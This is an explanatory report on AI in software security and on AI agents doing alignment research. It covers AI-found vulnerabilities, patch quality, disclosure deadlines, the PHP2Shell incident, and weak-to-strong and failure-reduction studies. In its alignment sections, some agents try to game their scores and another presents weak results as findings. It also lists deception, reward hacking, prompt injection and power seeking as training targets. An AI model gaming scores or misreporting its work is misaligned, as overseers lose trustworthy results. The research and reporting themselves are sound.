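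Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already good at it. The practical gain may be fewer false alarms, since a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch also thought Mythos judged the severity of flaws better than its predecessors did, which is consistent with Garrity's figures only if those predecessors judged it even less accurately.

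This supports part of what Schneier wrote. He called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and the public evidence doesn't show a large lead. But it doesn't rule one out, as a reader commenting on his post pointed out. The dispute matters less for defenders than it might seem. If older and cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, more defenders can afford to search, and so can more attackers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* still puts the cost at a few thousand dollars for each flaw worth acting on.

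### Can AI write the patch?

A good patch has to close every route to the flaw and leave the rest of the program working as before. For the online shop that accepted an order for minus two shirts, an AI system could add a check to the website's order form that blocks the exploit that revealed the flaw. But if the shop's phone app sends orders by another route, the flaw is still there. A clumsier patch might reject every negative number and stop the shop from processing returns.

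AI models often fail to fully repair difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions and sometimes let the models test a patch and try again. The models often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, reports that across the study, 26.0% of the patches fully worked, while 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

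The security company Trail of Bits objected that the test was unfair. Some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden them to run tests, and the researchers hadn't used the models' highest reasoning settings. By Trail of Bits' count, 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw, but the company acknowledged that this figure is too generous because blocking one exploit isn't a full repair. Maintainers need full repairs, so the test's stricter figure is more useful to them.

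A broader test called PatchBench falls between them. It covers 213 flaws of varying difficulty in C and C++ programs. It includes measures to stop models from recalling the published fix, and it checks that each patch removes the whole flaw and leaves the program working. Wheeler reports that AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best one repaired 59% of the flaws, and 67 of the flaws were not repaired by any system.

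AI does better when the repair takes only a line or two. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system, was sceptical at first but told Zemlin that some AI patches were "pretty good". Stenberg found that a few of the patches in the November reports were almost exactly right, but people more often had to write the fix themselves.

Someone has to review even a good patch. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that the reviewer of a patch for a complex flaw often has to understand the code well enough to have written the patch. If so, AI saves much less time on difficult flaws than on easy ones. It may save more by checking new code before release, when there is no installed software to repair. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners already use Mythos this way.

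### Proving that code is correct

A more ambitious remedy is to write code that provably lacks certain kinds of flaw. In formal verification, a person states in mathematical language what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code always does it. Testers might try 1,000 orders in an online shop, while a proof could establish that no order, whatever its quantity, leaves the shop owing the customer money.

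Such proofs are possible for real software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the core of an operating system called seL4 meets its specification. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of hackers access to one part of the computer on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, and they couldn't break into the rest. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues used random programs to test 11 compilers, which turn source code into a form that computers can run, and found errors in all of them. One of them, CompCert, comes with a proof, and its errors were in the parts that the proof didn't cover.

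The main obstacle has been the amount of work required. Proving seL4 correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. AI could reduce that work, and nobody would have to trust the AI system, because a small, well-tested program can check its proofs however complicated they are. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language designed for this kind of work, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the more widely used language Rust, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. On a related test in Dafny, where the model has to complete the proof for an existing program, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these problems were small, so the results don't show that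 AI could write something as large as a verified web browser.

A proof covers only what is in the specification. If the shop's owner forgets to specify that a discount code works only once, a verified program may still let customers reuse it. AI can help write the specification, but a person still has to decide whether it captures what the shop needs. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the machine. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware works correctly, and in 2018 researchers showed that common processors could leak secrets even when the software running on them had no errors.

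A cheaper step is to rewrite old programs in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rules out a large class of mistakes in how programs handle memory. Stenberg estimates that Rust would have prevented 14, or about 17%, of the 81 vulnerabilities that the team behind curl, a well-maintained project, had confirmed in 2026 by November. One AI-written Rust version of curl cost $8,600, according to its developers. The conversion took about three weeks, during which curl's own team fixed over 200 bugs that are still in the Rust version.

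A verified program would have the same problem, because each change to the code may require a change to the proof, and curl's developers make about 11 changes a day. Verification therefore suits small, stable components that a lot of other software depends on, such as encryption libraries and the core of an operating system. If AI makes proofs easy enough to redo after every change, developers could verify much more of the software people use.

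## Do the repairs reach users before attackers strike?

Until developers can prove most software correct, users depend on patches. Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software have no patch yet. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, and maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws, about one in eight.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

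Suppose a model suspects that a free program for running online shops accepts orders for minus two shirts. Several things have to happen before the shops are safe:

1. The model records the suspected flaw as a candidate.
2. A reviewer at an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report.
3. Anthropic or the firm sends the report privately to the program's maintainers.
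4. A maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a patch or corrects a suggested one, and releases a new version.
5. Each shop, or the company that hosts its website, installs the new version.

A model can produce reports of possible flaws around the clock, but people do most of the remaining work. Reviewers have to make the program fail, check that nobody has already fixed the flaw, and explain it to someone who has never heard of it. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

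By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, and many were waiting because nobody had time to report them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports without outside review because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. Those maintainers hear about flaws sooner but have to check the findings themselves.

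Reviewers may also have to read about the same flaw twice. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Anthropic put the number of unreviewed reports at nearly 5,000 in early October. That number fell when Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November.

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, posted Anthropic's figures from 22 May to a security mailing list, which makes a comparison possible:

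| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

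The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken or describe flaws that aren't worth fixing, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May, Anthropic also pointed out that most reports were recent and predicted that many more patches would follow. Recency is a weaker explanation now, more than five months later, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of those reports.

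Anthropic also warns that its count of patches doesn't show how widely users have installed them, and it publishes no count of installations.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counts far fewer repairs, 217, and says the result looks like "a staggering failure".

Anthropic's figure of 629 counts every reported flaw for which it knows maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Garrity's figure of 217 counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of fingerprints of its findings. Cornelißen compared the two sources and treats the 217 as part of the 629. The ledger may lag because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until the end of its disclosure window, the time a software maker gets to fix a reported flaw before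 the finder publishes it.

Repairs also seem to have stalled in the ledger but not on Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard total rose by 208, from the 421 patches VulnCheck quoted in September to 629. Garrity's search of public records also suggests that 217 is too low. The search found 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a vulnerability's record when they release a fix.

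Garrity also compares the 629 patches with all 37,966 candidates, of which they make up only 1.7%. That comparison is fair for judging the whole effort, but maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about, so it is better to judge them by comparing the patches with the 5,087 reports.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck's article ends by advertising its products. Anthropic sells the models that found the flaws. These interests may explain why the two companies describe the results differently, but they don't make either count wrong. Both counts show that most of the reported flaws remain unrepaired.

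Garrity knew of real attacks on only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. Defenders may have dealt with the others first, or attackers may not have found them useful. Delays in reporting can also waste reviewers' work. In September, VulnCheck listed 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### Companies and volunteers

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic said in May that customers had used its commercial scanner to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source projects.

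The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't say how many companies took part or how serious the flaws were. Its explanation for the difference is still plausible. A company can tell its own engineers to fix its own program, while an open-source flaw usually has to be reported privately to a volunteer. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

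Maintainers must also handle reports from everyone else who has an AI system. The security team for PHP, a programming language used to build websites, published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and late October. In that time it also worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). AI helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

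Curl's maintainers have changed their rules in response to what they call an "avalanche" of reports. According to Cornelißen, they have required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly since 26 October. The team no longer has to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can read them too.

### How quickly do attackers strike?

One measure of how much time defenders have is the number of days between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first detected attack. If a maintainer announces a flaw on Monday and someone first detects an attack on Thursday, the interval is three days. If the first detection came on the Friday before the announcement, the interval is minus three days.

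Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, reports that the Zero Day Clock project's average for these intervals was almost two months in 2024, 21.5 days in 2025 and minus eight hours as of 23 July 2026. More than 80% of the exploits detected in real attacks used flaws that were still unknown or undisclosed. Geenens is an executive at Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, but the figures come from a separate project.

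The drop is so large that some of it is probably real, but the figures may overstate it. The 2026 average covers less than seven months. If the project groups flaws by the year of disclosure, slower attacks on 2026 flaws haven't happened yet and will raise the average. The project also leaves out flaws that nobody has attacked, so its figures don't measure how likely an attack is.

The figures also don't show how much of the change is due to AI. Geenens argues that AI shortens the work of turning a flaw into an exploit. It also gives attackers a reason to use a secret flaw quickly, before somebody else finds it.

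When attackers strike before a flaw is disclosed, a quick patch comes too late for the first victims but can still protect everyone else. Installing it quickly matters because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work out how to attack anyone still using the old one.

### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

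One flaw involved the limit on how much memory PHP may use for a request, such as a visitor opening a page. If a request hit the limit while PHP was preparing some internal data, PHP could leave that data half prepared and later treat it as complete. The other flaw could cause PHP to keep using memory from an earlier request after certain fatal errors. An attacker could exploit flaws like these to run their own code on the server.

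The developers had first seen signs of the memory problem in 2024, while fixing an issue that an outside audit had found. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team designed several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash, or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team needed consensus and couldn't reach it, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

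AI-assisted audits made the old worry that attackers will strike before repairs reach users urgent. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 through Patch the Planet. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) describes Patch the Planet as an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The security company Wiz reported another way to attack on 24 August.

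The repair then became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked around the clock, including weekends. The patches came out 71 days after Calif's report. Although AI had helped expose the danger, people still had to choose a fix that wouldn't break much of the web.

The plan was to publish the flaws and the patches together, so that attackers would get no head start. But on 20 October, two days before the intended release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user says they didn't know about the embargo, the agreement to keep the flaws secret until a set time. Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people develop exploits, according to *PHP says AI review of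 critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. Before they could publish it, the software supplier Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, shipped the fix in its own products. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits justified the decision. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports didn't hold up.

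Evidence from Amazon complicates that dispute. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes the company's finding that somebody tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. The target was a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether the recorded attempts would have worked on real systems. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The public evidence is consistent with that, but at least one attacker also knew of the flaws before users could install a patch.

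Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Japanese banks also went offline, Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Going offline protected the sites but shut out their users.

Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws increased sharply soon after the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). By 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread successful exploitation. Attackers had broken into a researcher's honeypot 35 times, but the researcher had set it up to be easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks also withdrew its claim linking an attack on a European government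 agency to the flaws.

*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA later confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Researchers at the security company Dream found signs of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers. The victims included a network linked to the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with an exploit for the servers' operating system.

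In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't prove that it had, because rapid patching and taking websites offline may have prevented some attacks. The flaws were also hard to exploit. According to one explanation that Tsai links to, an attacker's requests have to reach the same slot on a server, but other visitors to a busy site keep changing the order. That obstacle may not last. The head of Trail of Bits says the company has an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary servers under load.

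Many servers may never get the repair. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (15%) on versions that the developers no longer update. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might not receive a patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the developers fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities on 19 November, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

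### Should finders wait 30 days or 90?

Software maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a reported flaw before it is made public. On 16 November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would give them only 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

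Anthropic argues that the old window for fixing flaws was based on the assumptions that people would fix them at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. AI can now help write the fix, and another model may well find the same flaw. The PHP case supports the second point, since Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day and an attacker had an exploit before the release.

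Earlier disclosure can also help users who don't yet have a patch, because they can take a vulnerable service offline or block suspicious requests. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, describes a temporary filter that was available to the company's customers almost four hours before PHP released its fix.

But the PHP case also shows the danger of a short deadline. A 30-day deadline from Calif's report would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the patches were ready. Publishing the flaw then would have alerted attackers to it before most websites could repair it. A team rushing to meet the deadline might also have released a worse patch, and even the one that took 71 days was incomplete.

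Under Anthropic's policy, if a flaw can't be fixed quickly, for example because it affects critical infrastructure, the company will agree on a different schedule with the software's maker. Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or another protective measure where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline remains seven days.

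The change may have less effect than it appears to. Garrity found in June that ten of Anthropic's unpublished findings had passed the 90-day limit. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed. Reports sent without outside review made up 63% of the total in November, so if that share holds, the shorter window may not apply to most of Anthropic's reports.

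## Can AI do research that makes AI systems safer?

When an AI system reports a vulnerability, someone can check the report by trying to exploit the flaw. Alignment research can seldom be checked so directly. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 avoided this problem by using outcome-gradable tasks, which a computer can score objectively. AI agents outscored experienced researchers on those tasks, but agents have done much worse on open-ended research questions.

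### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People who build a superintelligent system will have to train something more capable than themselves. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem is called weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. A model with half a billion weights stood in for the people, and one with four billion stood in for the smarter system.

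In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers to the same question and predicts which one people preferred. The weak model labels a set of these pairs and makes many mistakes. The strong model learns from those labels without seeing which answers people actually preferred. It might copy the weak model's mistakes, but it may already have learned enough about good answers to outperform the weak model, if the training brings that knowledge out.

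The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and *C* is its accuracy after learning from the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75.

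Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000. In the example above, the researchers' result would correspond to 64.6% accuracy and the agents' result to 79.4%.

The nine agents had separate workspaces but shared their findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.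 When they could plan for themselves, they tried an idea in a small test before running a full one.

The contest favoured the agents. Even if both researchers had worked ten hours a day, they would have spent 140 hours on the problem, compared with the agents' 800. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to fit their methods to the test. In both Anthropic studies, some agents tried to game their scores, and the researchers discarded the attempts they caught.

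### A method the agents found

Several of the agents' successes came from approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One of the stranger methods, Overlap Density, reached a PGR of 0.75.

An experienced recruiter who joins a company might have to learn its standards from 1,000 applications that a careless trainee has sorted into "interview" and "reject". The recruiter notices that one rejected application closely resembles ten that the trainee marked "interview". That rejection is probably a mistake, so the recruiter ignores it.

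Overlap Density applies the same reasoning to the weak teacher's labels. The strong model represents each example internally as a long list of numbers, and similar examples get similar lists. The method favours examples whose labels match those of similar examples, and also considers other signs, such as how sure the teacher was. It then discards the worse half of the examples and trains the strong model on the rest.

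The researchers also applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still double the human result. The runner-up reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, and those were much less accurate for code.

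When the researchers used one of the agents' methods to train a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own production system, the model improved by only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached only 0.78 on the chat task. The trial tested a single method and used a crude way of reading the model's preferences, so a better trial might succeed. So far, the evidence for these methods comes from small models.

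### Searching for cures to ten failures

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents the more practical job of finding training methods that would reduce ten common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one small open-weight model with two to seven billion weights.

The work went as follows:

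1. Four helper agents survey the published research on the failure.
2. Each of the five agents reads the survey and the results so far, and chooses a training method.
3. The agent writes a short paper that explains the method, before it has any results.
4. Monitoring models compare the paper with the code and reject methods that break the rules.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
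6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Because the paper comes first, an agent can't make up a reason for its success afterwards. Agents also aren't allowed to use test data or to have the small model imitate a more capable one. The ban on imitation makes the experiment more realistic, because developers aligning the most capable model in the world will have no better model for it to imitate.

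The agents' best method for reducing deception trains a small model to correct false statements in the passages it continues. The model can name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it often goes along with the error when it has to continue a passage that gives the capital as Sydney. Training it only to correct such passages might teach it to contradict everything it reads. The agents' method pairs each false passage with one that is identical except that the statement is true. The model learns to correct the false passage and continue the true one, and the truth of the statement is the only difference it can learn from. The core of the best human idea for reducing deception was also to train the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure.

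### How the scoring works

The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five tests of each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original result and a perfect result the training had closed:

share of gap closed = (result after − result before) / (1 − result before)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes the root (the cube root for three tests). Suppose that an agent tries to reduce sycophancy and gets these results:

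| Test | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Gives honest feedback on the user's writing | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Tells users when they behaved badly in a quarrel | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4. If the model had stayed at 0.50 on the quarrels, its share there would be 0, and so would the whole score, however well it did on the other two tests. An ordinary average would still have given it 0.53.

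This strictness is meant to catch methods that work on one test but not on others. When the researchers let one team work on a single test of prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The researchers also kept one test of each failure hidden from the agents. For sycophancy, the hidden test used a new set of questions in which the user keeps applying pressure. Some hidden tests were less demanding. For example, the one for power seeking used different games from the same collection of text adventures as the agents' own tests.

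Finally, the researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected any method that clearly damaged one of these. This capability check was loose, and Anthropic acknowledges in an appendix that it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic writes in its short summary of the study that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. Chen and colleagues write more carefully that the methods "largely" preserved capabilities.

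### How well the methods worked

In Anthropic's main runs, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how its work is scored | 96% |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, though it can give the right answer | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading | 79% |
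| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Uses secret or harmful means to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
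| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The agents were trying to improve these figures, so the hidden tests are better evidence. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden test and used it to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and those models improved too.

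They also audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents difficult situations, talks to the trained model and rates its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings in almost every comparison, but by widely varying amounts. In three-turn conversations, the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, even though the method had closed 82% of the gap on the agents' own tests.

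For both of these failures, a mid-ranked method did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. The agents' final gains in score may therefore have come mostly from fitting the tests better. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, which is too few to be sure.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods under the same rules. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures.

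The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. For sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

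But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, and couldn't revise them. The agents saw a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts at a typical failure. Picking the highest of 150 scores also makes the agents look better than they are, because every score includes some luck and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They take it as a reason to divide the work, so that people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

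One of Anthropic's headline comparisons exaggerates the difference further. According to the company's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the human proposals. The best human proposal for deception closed 68%, compared with 82% in the agents' main run.

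In another experiment, the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea, let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and allowed revisions in both groups. The two groups did about equally well, so one more idea from an experienced researcher added little. But the agents still drew on earlier human work. Every agent could read a survey of published research, and 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy followed a single published technique. In a small trial without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29% of the sycophancy gap and agents without it closed 21%.

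### From small models to a commercial one

The agents could try so many methods because small models take little compute to train, but people worry about larger models. The researchers therefore also ran the search on two open-weight models, with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. Twelve agents worked on each for a week, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger.

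The agents could have scored much higher by making the models less useful, since a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. The researchers had expected this, so they rejected any method that made a model refuse more harmless requests. On the 32-billion-weight model, the best rejected method scored 48, compared with 22 for the best accepted one.

The most realistic trial used one Claude model to align another. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training examples. The best set, which contained only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

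This result is much more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, and it is close to what OpenAI proposed in 2023, with a weaker system aligning a stronger one. But the two models were almost equally strong, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final figures, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems that the audit doesn't measure. And the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

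### Research without a score

Much of alignment research has no score to improve. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe an automated programme that ends by estimating the probability that the next model isn't secretly working against its developers. No standard test can grade that estimate.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle open questions. The team, from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, obtained two AI papers that were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's main research question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and access to chips and the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

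The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agent added caveats instead of changing it. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

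Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agent ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in the August study, where it received a score after every half-hour of training. In this case it had to decide for itself what counted as progress, and it did so badly.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter.

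People also seem to matter more when the task is to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes experiments in which agents created new tests for AI systems, but people still played a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. Human ideas didn't help the August agents, but those agents started with tests that people had already chosen and checked.

AI models are also weak at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference, and estimates that another researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten points. Agreement with researchers also doesn't prove that a choice is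 correct, since the proposal they preferred might fail when tried.

### How well do models choose experiments?

A researcher with a fixed problem still has to decide what to try next and what to conclude from the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight AI research tasks, including one kind of safety work: training models to withstand malicious prompts. The model being tested describes experiments and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent runs them, so the model's own coding skill doesn't affect its score.

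For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that expert took 40 chip-hours to reach a result and a model took 20 to reach the same result, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 4.8, which ran the August alignment study, had a multiplier of 0.84, so agents built on the newer model might do better at the same work. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it took 14 months to double.

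The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no clear sign of speeding up. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result.

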